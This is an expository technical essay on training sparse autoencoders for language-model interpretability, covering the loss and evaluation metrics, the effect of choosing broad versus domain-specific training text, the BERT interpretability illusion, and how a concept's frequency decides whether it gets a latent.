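# Training Interpretability Methods on All of a Model's Inputs or on a Subset: Sparse Autoencoders, Rare Concepts and Domain Data

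## Sparse autoencoders and the data they are trained on

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can name. They collect the training data by running text through the language model and recording this activity. Most researchers choose a broad sample of text that resembles everything the model learned from, but some choose medical exam questions, chat logs or passages retrieved for a particular topic. The choice affects which parts the SAE finds.

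### Activations, features and superposition

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. Reading an activation one number, or neuron, at a time works badly. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a tiny one-layer language model with 512 neurons and found a single neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

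Interpretability researchers therefore mostly look for directions in the space of activations. A feature is a property that the model itself represents, such as "this text is in Arabic script". The working assumption is that the model represents a feature by adding some amount of a fixed vector to the activation. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed in small artificial networks that a layer can hold more of these directions than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. The directions then have to overlap, and this works only because few features are present at once.

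*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. Two features, each either present (1) or absent (0), share a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. Because h is positive when only the first feature is present and negative when only the second is, a simple nonlinear readout recovers both, except when both are present and cancel to zero. If each feature appears independently with probability p, the readout accounts for a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which is 99% at p = 0.01 and 57% at p = 0.3. How well a readout can tell two features apart therefore depends partly on how often they appear together in the text.

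### Training an SAE

Sparse autoencoders are trained on a large set of a model's activations. Bricken and colleagues ran 40 million passages through their model from the Pile, the public text collection it had been trained on, and kept the activations of 250 tokens from each passage, for a total of 10 billion vectors. They shuffled these so that every training batch mixed many passages, and used just over 8 billion of them.

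Each vector **x** then goes through the SAE. An encoder turns it into a list of non-negative numbers **f**, one for each latent. A latent is one entry in the SAE's dictionary, with a rule for when it fires and a direction that it adds when it does. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's value and sums the results into a reconstruction **x̂**:

$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_d) + \mathbf{b}_e), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_d$$

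The matrices W and the biases **b** are what training adjusts, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The number of latents is the SAE's width, which Bricken and colleagues varied from 512 to 131,072. Training minimises this loss over the set X of stored activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{\mathbf{x}\in X}\left(\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|\mathbf{f}\|_1\right)$$

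The squared error pushes the reconstruction towards the original. The other term penalizes the sum of the latent values, with weight λ, so that most latents stay at zero for any given token. Without this penalty, an SAE with more latents than dimensions could copy its input, and there would be no reason for a latent to correspond to anything.

This is the ReLU version, whose penalty depends on the size of the latent values as well as on how many are active, so it shrinks all of them towards zero. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) adopted TopK, which keeps the k largest latents for each token, sets the rest to zero and drops the penalty. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold, below which it stays at zero, and penalises the number of active latents instead of their size. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby,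 2025) uses JumpReLU for SAEs trained on medical text. So does its baseline, Gemma Scope, a public collection of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models.

Some latents stop firing during training and never recover. In Gao and colleagues' tests, up to 90% of latents went dead without countermeasures. Two fixes reduced this to 7% in their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents. Bricken and colleagues restart a dead latent by pointing it at an activation that the SAE currently reconstructs badly. They draw that activation from the training text, so the repair also depends on which text was chosen.

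### L0, explained variance and loss recovered

Comparisons of SAEs rely heavily on L0, explained variance and loss recovered. L0 is the average number of latents active per token, so a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstructions reproduce, calculated as one minus the ratio of the error's variance to the activations' variance. To measure loss recovered, researchers replace the activations in the running language model with the reconstructions and compare how much worse its next-token predictions get with how much worse they get when zeros replace the activations.

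In a made-up example, three test tokens activate 2, 3 and 4 latents, so L0 is the average, 3. The activations have a variance of 50 and the reconstruction errors a variance of 10, so explained variance is 1 − 10/50, or 80%. The language model's prediction loss is 3.0 with its original activations, 3.2 with the SAE's reconstructions in their place, and 5.0 with zeros in their place. The reconstructions raise the loss by 0.2 and zeros raise it by 2.0, so loss recovered is 1 − 0.2/2.0, or 90%.

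That last figure overstates how well SAEs work. As Gao and colleagues point out, zeroing a layer's activations damages the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison. Their 16-million-latent SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss on GPT-4, but GPT-4 running on the reconstructions predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute. Some researchers replace activations with their mean instead of with zeros, so their scores can't be compared with those based on zeroing.

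High explained variance does not by itself show that an SAE's latents correspond to features. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions and trained SAEs with 3,200 latents on them. Two SAE variants, one of them JumpReLU, explained about 67% of the variance but closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions. The result depends heavily on the variant, since TopK recovered nearly all the directions under the same constant firing rate.

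All three measures depend on the text that supplies the test tokens. O'Neill and colleagues define L0 as an expectation over a data distribution, and the variances and average losses used in the other two are also computed on a particular sample of text. An SAE therefore has one explained variance on web text and another on medical text, and a reported figure is incomplete unless the text it was measured on is given.

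### Working out what a latent means

The usual way to interpret a latent is to collect the passages on which it fires most strongly and look for what they share. Bricken and colleagues examined a latent that responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of all tokens on which the latent fires. That share rises from 25% where the latent barely fires to 98% where it fires most strongly. The top examples alone therefore make the latent look more specific to Arabic than it is. Bricken and colleagues sampled from the whole range of strengths to correct for this.

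People can't read examples for millions of latents, so researchers use language models to interpret them. One model gets passages with the activation strengths marked and writes a short explanation. A model then gets only the explanation and some new passages, and predicts where the latent activates. Bricken and colleagues used 49 examples to write each explanation and 60 to test it, and scored it by the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, replaced this simulation with yes-or-no questions that take less compute. In detection, the scoring model predicts whether a whole passage activates the latent. In fuzzing, it gets passages with certain tokens marked and predicts whether those tokens activate the latent.

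These scores are useful for sorting latents, but they don't establish what a latent means. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "the word stop" scored highly under the older simulation method, even though that explanation also covers many cases where the latent doesn't fire. In another experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, SAEs with some weights frozen at random values, or held close to them, scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normally trained SAEs.

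### Why the text is part of the method

The loss above is an average over X, the stored activations, and depends on the language model only through them. Running the same language model on different text gives a different X, so the best dictionary can change too. A concept adds little to the average if it seldom appears in the text, and nothing if it never appears. For example, a sparse autoencoder trained only on activations from English novels will not learn a latent for Arabic script, except by accident.

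What an SAE learns depends on which features occur together in its training data, as well as on how often each occurs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate two features that always occur together in the activation dataset. And if a property adds the same vector to every training activation, the decoder's bias can absorb it, so no latent is needed. O'Neill and colleagues used uniformity in a similar way when they put their 195,000 medical questions into one standard layout, so that the SAE would need fewer latents for the text's structure and have more left for its contents.

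The latents might describe the text and have little to do with the model. Bricken and colleagues tested this by shuffling the weights of their trained model, which destroys whatever it had learned, and training an SAE on the result. Many of the latents they got fired on a single token such as "span" or "file", and the others mostly fired on sets of contexts that the researchers could not make sense of. The latents from the shuffled model still had a higher median score in automated scoring than those from the real one, because single-token latents are easy to explain. A better check is whether switching a latent on or off changes the model's predictions in a way that fits the latent's explanation, since SAE training doesn't use those effects. The Arabic latent passes this check because removing it makes the model worse at predicting Arabic script.

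How much text to use is a separate question from which text to use, but the two are often confused because a restricted corpus is often small. O'Neill and colleagues trained on 49 million tokens, less than a hundredth of the 8 billion activations in *Towards Monosemanticity*. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suggests that good reconstruction may require substantially less data than current large-scale training uses. Reproducing the same latents in a separate training run takes more data, and becomes more reliable as the amount of data grows.

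### Model, training text and test text

An SAE study involves a model that supplies the activations, a body of text that researchers run through the model to train the SAE, and a body of text on which they interpret and test the latents. "A medical SAE" could mean that any of these is restricted to medicine. O'Neill and colleagues use Gemma 2 models of two sizes, which are general-purpose language models, and leave their weights unchanged. Whatever the models learned about Python or French cooking is still in those weights, but medical questions rarely activate it.

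Isolating the effect of the training text ideally means holding the model and the test text fixed. A comparison that Shi and colleagues attribute to Makelov and colleagues comes close. It uses GPT-2 small on a single task, working out who receives something in sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to…". SAEs trained on sentences from the task beat SAEs trained on the full pretraining distribution in every test of whether the latents capture and control the model's behaviour. However, the task-specific SAEs needed less compute, so they also got a wider search over training settings, and some of the gap may come from that tuning.

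The share of an SAE's latents that appear dead can depend on the test text, even without retraining. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of web text through a Gemma 2 SAE with 131,000 latents, and on average 15% of the latents in a layer never fired. On the Pile, which was closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% never fired. Anyone who had tested only on the web text might have wrongly concluded that many working latents were dead.

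The concept a neuron or latent appears to encode can also change with the dataset. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) examined single neurons in BERT, an earlier language model, by collecting the sentences that activated them most. A neuron would seem to encode a simple concept within one dataset but something else in another. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) describes the concepts from different datasets as entirely unrelated. The 2021 paper's remedy was to test every interpretation on several datasets. The problem is serious for an SAE trained on one domain, because a latent that looks like "infectious disease" on clinical text may fire on quite different things elsewhere, which clinical text alone can't reveal.

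Some SAEs are trained on narrow data because the model itself is specialised. Researchers have trained SAEs on networks that only play chess or Othello, and *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) does the same for a network that forecasts the weather. The inputs are narrow, but they are everything the network was built to handle, so the SAE is trained on the model's full distribution. The same applies to an SAE for a protein or genome model that is trained on a broad sample of sequences. By contrast, training an SAE for a general model on medical text alone leaves out most of what the model can do.

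Good results on specialised models are therefore weak evidence for restricting the inputs of a general one. Results on specialised models are also mixed. In Karvonen and colleagues' chess experiments, as summarised by Shi and colleagues, the best SAEs scored 0.48 on whether individual latents could identify properties of the board. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained with labels directly on the activations, scored 0.98. The SAEs missed much of the information in the activations even though the training games covered the model's whole domain.

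## Why most unsupervised methods train on the full input distribution

SAE training is unsupervised, so nobody labels the text or specifies which concepts the SAE should learn. Apart from settings such as width and sparsity, researchers influence the result mainly through the text they choose. Most choose a broad sample (full-distribution training), mostly because of how they plan to use the dictionary.

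### The case for a general dictionary

Researchers rarely know in advance which features matter. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Anthropic's commercial language model Claude 3 Sonnet. In an example involving deception, they found an active latent for internal conflict, which they say they might not have predicted. Training an SAE also doesn't require an assumption about how the model represents a feature. Templeton and colleagues cite a network that plays the board game Othello. Researchers first assumed that it recorded whether each square held a black or a white piece, but it turned out to record whether the piece belonged to the current player or to the opponent.

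Starting without an assumption doesn't guarantee finding the right features, as the low scores of the chess SAEs show. But using a narrow corpus brings back some guesswork about which text contains the features researchers don't yet know about. Bricken and colleagues believed that very large datasets were necessary to characterise the features of a model trained on a large and diverse corpus. They also found that latents seemed sharper and easier to interpret with more data, though this was a subjective judgement and concerned the amount of text, not its variety.

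A general dictionary can also be reused for many questions. Templeton and colleagues point out that once researchers have trained an SAE, they can find latents relevant to a new question with one or a few well-chosen prompts. A linear probe may need a new labelled dataset for every concept. The initial SAE training can take considerable compute and storage. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) used more than 20% of the compute that went into training GPT-3, and stored about 20 pebibytes (roughly 20 million gigabytes) of activations. Few groups could repeat that for each topic they want to study, so a reusable dictionary is attractive. It is less certain that one SAE can serve every purpose, and an experiment on how chat models refuse requests is evidence against it.

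A latent may also mean something different outside the text that researchers used to interpret it. Bricken and colleagues require a description of when a latent fires to make sense on a diverse dataset, which can include artificial examples written to test it. This matters if the latent will be used for monitoring. Suppose a latent fires on drug doses in clinical notes and on ingredient quantities in recipes. Someone who had only looked at clinical notes would call it a dosage latent, and a monitor built on it would raise false alarms on recipes. Templeton and colleagues similarly argue that if researchers want to use interpretability to show that a model will behave safely once it is in use, their analysis has to hold on inputs unlike the ones they studied.

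Some researchers want to trace circuits, which are sets of connected features that together produce a behaviour. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs on every layer and sublayer of two Gemma 2 models because they considered a comprehensive suite essential for this kind of analysis. Their argument is about covering layers and only partly applies to covering text. Answering a question about a drug dose probably involves features for medicine and more general ones for numbers, negation and the form of a question. A medical SAE can learn latents for the general features too, because they also occur in medical text. It is more likely to fail on a circuit that crosses domains, such as one that turns a description of a dosing rule into Python code.

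Finally, SAEs are easier to compare if they are trained on the same text. Lieberum and colleagues released a series with six widths, from about 16,000 to 524,000 latents, all trained on the same data, so that others could study feature splitting, the tendency for one latent in a narrow SAE to become several more specific latents in a wider one. If each width had used different text, nobody could tell whether a latent had split because of the width or the text. For *Gemma Scope 2*, a follow-up for the newer Gemma 3 models, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) made the SAEs for chat models by continuing to train the SAEs for the base models (the versions before chat training), so they can compare the two directly.

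### What text the main suites use

"Full distribution" can mean several choices of text. The table gives the training text for four sets of SAEs. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of a language model's training, when the model learns from broad text before its developers turn it into a chat assistant.

| SAEs | Language model | Broad text used | Chat data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | A one-layer research model | The Pile, the model's own training text | The model has no chat version |
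| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | Text similar to parts of the pretraining data | None |
| Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 | Text from the pretraining distribution of Gemma 1, the previous generation | Pretraining documents between chat markers |
| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3 | Text from Gemma 3's own pretraining distribution | The chat models' replies to user prompts |

The two Gemma suites use different data to train SAEs for chat models. For the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues took the same documents as before and put two markers in front of each one, the marker that opens a user's turn followed by the marker that opens the model's reply. The training data therefore had the format of a chat but contained no conversations. They excluded the opening marker's activations from training because these are much larger than the rest and identical in every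 document. McDougall and colleagues first trained SAEs on pretraining text, then finetuned them on the Gemma 3 chat models' answers to user prompts, together with the prompts themselves, which came from two public collections, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Google DeepMind (2025) released the Gemma 3 suite in December 2025 and presented the chat versions as tools for analysing chatbot behaviour.

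Researchers can also restrict the length of the text. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained their largest SAE, for GPT-4, on 40 billion tokens, but in stretches of only 64 tokens, roughly a short paragraph. They say this may be too short to exhibit GPT-4's most interesting behaviours. A feature that tracks an argument over several pages is unlikely to appear in such text, however varied its subjects.

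Related methods depend on data in the same way. A transcoder uses sparse latents to predict a network block's output from its input, so it describes a step of computation instead of a single activation. A crosscoder uses one shared set of latents to reconstruct activations from several layers, because the network may spread a feature across them. McDougall and colleagues trained both kinds for Gemma 3 on pretraining text, with chat-finetuned versions of each. Parameter decomposition splits the network's weights, instead of its activations, into parts, and aims for only a few parts to matter on any one input. Judging which parts matter still requires a set of inputs, so the method can miss a computation that none of them triggers.

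### Methods that start from a hypothesis

Other interpretability methods use narrow data because the researcher already has a hypothesis. To train a linear probe for sentiment, for example, researchers label some sentences as positive or negative. The sentences need to vary in sentiment, and it helps if little else varies with it, but adding text about chemistry or tax law would not improve the probe.

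Circuit discovery often uses templates for the same reason. In the task about Mary and John described earlier, researchers can swap the names and keep the rest of the sentence the same. If the model's answer changes, they can trace which internal activations carried the change. In causal abstraction, researchers make the hypothesis more explicit by writing down a small algorithm that might describe what the model does. They then swap activations between two inputs and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Two samples of varied web text would differ in so many ways that researchers couldn't attribute the effect to the step being tested.

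The narrow dataset is acceptable here because a circuit for Mary and John is a claim only about sentences of that form, and a failed prediction counts against it. But the method can only confirm or reject what someone thought to test. Gao and colleagues used 61 yes-or-no classification tasks to check whether their SAEs contained features such as sentiment or the language of a text. They list a major limitation of this approach, which is that it relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural. By browsing latents, they also found one in GPT-2 that fires when an unexpected token breaks a repeating pattern, a feature few people would have built a dataset to look for.

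Templeton and colleagues compared sparse autoencoder latents with probes in a few case studies. They had found the latents by comparing examples that contained a concept with examples that didn't, and they made a simple probe direction from the same examples by subtracting one set of activations from the other. They couldn't interpret any of the probe directions from the text that activated them most. In most cases, adding the direction to the model's activations also failed to change its behaviour as expected, even where the latent had worked. Probes are normally trained on far more examples, so this comparison puts them at a disadvantage, and the researchers limit their conclusion to cases with only a few examples.

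An SAE trained on medical text falls between these approaches. The researcher has chosen a subject but has no hypothesis about which medical features exist, and so has no prediction to test. The latents still need interpreting after training, and the main evidence on how interpretation can go wrong comes from a model older than any of the SAEs above.

### The illusion in BERT

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce, Yuan and colleagues ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through BERT without further training. The datasets were Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and sentences from online novels. BERT adds a special token to each input, and they represented each sentence by that token's final-layer activation, a list of 768 numbers. For each neuron they studied, they collected the ten sentences in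 a dataset that activated it most.

In the Quora dataset, neuron 221 seemed to detect questions about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering dataset, its top sentences described historical events and opened with a date. In the novels, they were about characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

Two people looked for patterns in each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it was a top-ten set or a random one. Both found a pattern in 80% of the top-ten sets for neurons, but in only 14% of the sets of random sentences. They also found patterns in 82% of the top-ten sets for randomly chosen directions, so a clear pattern among the top examples is poor evidence that the model uses a direction for anything. Across the four datasets, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

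The researchers explain that the datasets occupy different regions of BERT's activation space. A simple linear classifier could predict with high accuracy which dataset a sentence came from. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along a given direction within one dataset are often neighbours and tend to share a theme. In another dataset, the sentences furthest along the same direction lie in a different region and share a different theme.

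They tested the second part by checking whether top sentences were as close to one another as each was to its nearest neighbours. On a scale where 1 means that the two sets of distances overlap completely, directions with a pattern averaged 0.026 and those without one averaged 0.010. The difference is statistically clear, but both scores are so low that I would not conclude from this evidence alone that closeness explains most of the patterns.

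 People also differ in how readily they see patterns: the six annotators found between 0.56 and 1.6 of them per direction.

Some patterns did hold across datasets. The researchers checked whether particular tokens became steadily more or less common as a neuron's value rose. This was true of 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs within a single dataset, but of only 1.9% in all four. If the results in the four datasets were independent, multiplying their rates would give about 0.5%. BERT therefore does seem to have some directions with a consistent meaning, but most patterns visible in one dataset don't carry over to the rest.

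These results concern neurons and random directions, which often mix several concepts. A good SAE latent should mix fewer, so the illusion may be milder for SAEs. But training an SAE only on medical text does nothing to discourage a latent from firing on unrelated things in other text. Researchers can check for this by running the finished SAE on other text, whatever they trained it on. The BERT results therefore support testing on broad data more than training on it.

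A broad corpus alone doesn't remove the problem either. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) examines neurons that predict a particular next token, using prompts from the Pile, which combines many smaller collections. Each set of top prompts came from at least two of these collections, which makes a consistent pattern more convincing. But if a neuron activates most strongly in only one kind of text, its top prompts could all come from a single collection, and the illusion could return.

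SAE reconstructions need similar testing. A reconstruction is a simplified approximation of the original activation, and a high score on the training text is weak evidence that the approximation will remain good on other text.

### The full distribution is also a sample

The same warning applies to general SAEs, because no one trains them on everything the model can process. Researchers outside an AI company usually can't sample its training data, so they use public web text instead. Even researchers inside the company use approximations. For example, the Gemma 2 SAEs were trained on text like Gemma 1's training data.

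Lieberum and colleagues tested their SAEs on separate parts of the Pile. Replacing activations with the SAEs' reconstructions damaged the model's predictions least on a collection of mathematics problems and most on Europarl, a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings. They suspect the SAEs did worst on Europarl because they were trained mostly on English text, but they didn't train an SAE on more multilingual text to check. Some kinds of text may also be easier to reconstruct than others. They suggest this is why the SAEs did well on the mathematics problems, which are very formulaic.

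Gaps in the training text don't always matter. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAE without images or chat-formatted text, yet its latent for the Golden Gate Bridge also fires on pictures of the bridge, and a latent for dialogue and assistants fires reliably on chat prompts. When they set the latter to a strongly negative value and asked the model who it was, the model called itself a person instead of an AI. Some latents therefore work on inputs unlike their training text, but these examples don't measure how many features the SAE missed because that text never activated them.

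Lieberum and colleagues' test on 1,024 replies from the Gemma 2 9B chat model has a similar limit. SAEs trained on the base model hurt the chat model's predictions almost as little as SAEs trained on the chat model. They reproduced a smaller share of the variation, and the researchers speculate that chat training adds some new features with little effect on next-token prediction. But the chat model's SAEs were trained only on ordinary documents placed between chat markers, so the comparison is weak evidence of what real conversations would have added.

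Training on the full distribution therefore means choosing a mixture of data, and a topic's share of that mixture can be very small. If 0.1% of a broad corpus were medical, an SAE's 8 billion training tokens would include 8 million medical tokens, about a sixth of the 49 million that O'Neill and colleagues used for their medical SAEs.

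## How a concept's frequency decides whether it gets a latent

An SAE has a fixed number of latents, and its training text usually contains far more concepts, so some concepts get no latent. A simple model of the training loss predicts which ones, and also explains why a topic that makes up 0.1% of a corpus may get few latents of its own.

### The capacity argument

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat SAE training as a problem of dividing N latents among the features in the data. Let pᵢ be the share of tokens on which feature i is present, and nᵢ the number of latents devoted to it. Let Lᵢ(nᵢ) be the average loss the feature causes when it is present, including both reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty. The average loss per token is then

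$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}] = \sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

In the simplest case, a feature is either absent or present at a fixed strength aᵢ, so one latent captures it completely and a second adds nothing. Without a latent, the SAE incurs a squared error of aᵢ² whenever the feature appears. With one, it incurs only the sparsity penalty, say λ per active latent. Giving feature i a latent therefore saves, per token of training text,

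$$s_i = p_i\,(a_i^2 - \lambda)$$

The best SAE gives its N latents to the N features with the largest savings. Michaud and colleagues set every strength to 1, so in their version the latents go to the N most frequent features.

A feature's strength can outweigh its frequency. If λ is 0.1, a latent for a feature of strength 1 that appears on one token in 10,000 lowers the average loss per token by 0.00009. A latent for a feature of strength 3 that appears on one token in 50,000 lowers it by about 0.00018, so the stronger feature gets a latent first even though it is five times rarer.

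With unlimited latents, the best SAE would have one for every feature whose aᵢ² is larger than λ, however rare the feature, because a latent that seldom fires seldom adds to the sparsity penalty. Rare features go without latents because the number of latents is limited and giving one to a common feature reduces the loss more. Changing the training text changes the frequencies pᵢ, and so the order in which features get latents.

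These losses barely lower explained variance. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) points out that the overall squared error can look good even when an SAE reconstructs rare features poorly. Suppose a typical token has about 20 features of equal strength. An SAE that misses 10,000 concepts, each of which appears on one token in a million, loses only about 0.05% of explained variance. The paper proposes an error measure that averages over features instead of tokens. Researchers can compute it only on artificial data, where they know the true features.

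### Where the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that features don't interfere, so that each latent responds to a single feature and different features lie in perpendicular directions. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that real features overlap. They also mention feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire on some inputs because a more specific latent fires instead.

When features tend to occur together, an SAE with too few latents can also blend them into one, an effect called feature hedging. Suppose an SAE has only one latent for diabetes and insulin, and insulin appears on 30% of the tokens where diabetes does. If the latent fires at a fixed strength whenever diabetes is present and points purely towards diabetes, the average squared error from the missing insulin feature is 0.3. If its direction also includes 0.3 of the insulin feature, the error falls to 0.21, so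 the blend gives a lower loss than a clean latent for diabetes, the more common concept.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations with 16,384 known features, many of them correlated or arranged in hierarchies. The SAEs had 4,096 latents, and if the simple argument held exactly, each latent would cleanly track one of the most frequent features. The best SAEs averaged an F1 score of only about 0.88, while linear probes trained on the 4,096 most frequent features averaged 0.97. (F1 combines false alarms and misses, and 1 is perfect.) When the researchers strengthened the correlations, explained variance rose and F1 fell slightly, as hedging would predict.

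The other assumption is that training finds the best allocation. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this in the experiment with artificial activations described earlier, where the SAEs had enough latents for every feature. In a more realistic version, feature frequencies ranged from about one example in 16 to one in 300,000. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three types only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

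So an SAE can miss rare features even when it has enough latents, probably because training includes so few examples of them. Rarity is only part of the explanation, though, since the three weaker types also failed when all features were equally common. Better training may help. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports that measures against dead latents substantially improved the recovery of known features. When an SAE misses a rare concept, it therefore makes sense to check for training problems before attributing the failure to the corpus.

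### Concept frequency in Claude 3 Sonnet

The best evidence from a real language model comes from Templeton and colleagues. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet short phrases such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token, and had the model write an explanation of each. A person then judged whether any explanation was specific to the concept. By this test, the SAE with 34 million latents covered only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude could list them all and name tens of streets in many of them.

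*Scaling Monosemanticity* tested which concepts get latents, using 100–200 single-word concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and counting how often each name appeared in text resembling the SAE's training data. Frequently mentioned elements almost always had a latent, while those mentioned rarely or never did not. Wider SAEs had latents for rarer concepts. For a given SAE, the frequency a concept needed to get a latent was similar across the four categories.

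A concept had an even chance of getting a latent at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents, meaning those that weren't dead. This held for all three SAEs:

| Width | Dead latents | Live latents (approx.) | One divided by live latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million tokens |
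| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | 1 in 12 million tokens |

The live counts are uncertain. Templeton and colleagues classed a latent as dead if it didn't fire in a sample of 10 million tokens. A latent that fires on one token in 12 million has a more than 40% chance of not firing in a sample that size, so the last row may leave out some working latents for rare concepts.

The pattern is roughly what we would expect from the capacity argument if concepts follow Zipf's law, under which the nth most common item is about 1/n as frequent as the most common one. If an SAE covers the N most common concepts, the rarest concept it covers has a frequency proportional to 1/N. Templeton and colleagues offer this connection only as speculation. The cutoff is gradual, and the chance that a concept has a latent rises along an S-shaped curve as its frequency increases.

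If the rule continues to hold, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs an SAE with about a billion live latents, over 80 times as many as the largest SAE had. If an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of a concept to learn it, the number of training tokens must also grow in proportion to the number of latents. Compute scales with the product of the two, so 80 times as many latents would then take about 6,400 times as much compute.

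An SAE may retain information about a concept even if the concept has no latent of its own. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" could together identify New York City. This may be enough for reconstruction, but it is inconvenient for anyone who wants to monitor or switch off a single concept.

Their experiment also can't show how much of the effect comes from the SAE's training text. That text closely resembled the data Claude had learned from, so concepts that were rare in one were generally rare in the other. Claude may represent rare concepts more weakly (a smaller aᵢ in the formula). If so, giving the SAE more text about those concepts would help less than their frequencies suggest. Separating the two effects would require training several SAEs on the same model with different mixtures of text.

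### How many features a model can hold

Even the largest of these SAEs may have latents for only a small fraction of Claude's features. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah notes that the largest SAE had latents for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, while Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections. He assumes that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, which suggests at least a hundred times as many features, each correspondingly rarer. Olah compares these missing features to dark matter and suggests that features below some frequency may be effectively impossible to find. His argument is informal and depends on Claude having a separate feature for each place instead of combining more general ones.

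Templeton and colleagues think that extracting every feature from every layer would take much more compute than training the model itself. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, objects that a model's parameter count limits how many features it can represent. If so, it is unclear whether finding them all would take that much compute.

Storing extra directions takes few neurons, so the objection may seem odd. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) cites a classical result that on the order of k log(m/k) neurons are enough when only k of m possible features are present in each input and the features can be read nonlinearly. With 20 features present at a time, going from a million possible features to a billion raises that figure by only about 64%.

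But a model also needs parameters to compute with its features. *Circuits in Superposition* describes a way to pack many small networks into one large network, and finds that the number that fits depends on their total parameter count, not their neuron count. The original calculation for networks with several layers was wrong because errors grew too much between layers, and *Circuits in Superposition 2* changes the construction to fix this. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit prove that, for a broad class of problems, computing m features takes at least on the order of m log m parameters.

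As a rough illustration, if the unknown constant in that result were 1 and the logarithm were to base 2, a model with 2 billion parameters could compute at most about 75 million features. This supports Bushnaq's point that the number of rare features is limited. But a complete SAE, with 75 million latents, would still need about 350 billion weights for a single layer if each activation had 2,304 numbers, as in Gemma 2 2B. A small model may also lack a feature for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, in which case no SAE could find one, however wide.

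### Mixing domain text into web text

Changing the training text can be much cheaper than adding latents. The following example is an illustration with made-up frequencies, not an experimental result. Suppose that a concept appears once in 10⁸ tokens of web text and once in 10⁴ tokens of domain text. The SAE has 32,768 latents, all live, so the rule of thumb from Claude 3 Sonnet puts the threshold at 1/32,768, or about 3 in 10⁵ tokens. If a share d of the training tokens comes from the domain, the concept's frequency in the mixture is

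$$p = d \times 10^{-4} + (1-d)\times 10^{-8}$$

| Domain share | Frequency in the mixture | Live latents needed | Result with 32,768 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 100 million | 100 million | Misses the concept |
| 10% | About 1 in 100,000 | About 100,000 | Misses the concept |
| 31% | About 1 in 32,000 | About 32,000 | Just passes |
| 100% | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | Passes easily |

With web text alone, the SAE would need about 3,000 times as many latents to reach the threshold. If 10% of the text were domain text, it would need about three times as many, and above roughly 31%, the existing latents would be enough. In a training run of 50 million tokens, the concept would appear 0.5 times on average with no domain text, about 500 times with 10% domain text, and 5,000 times with domain text alone.

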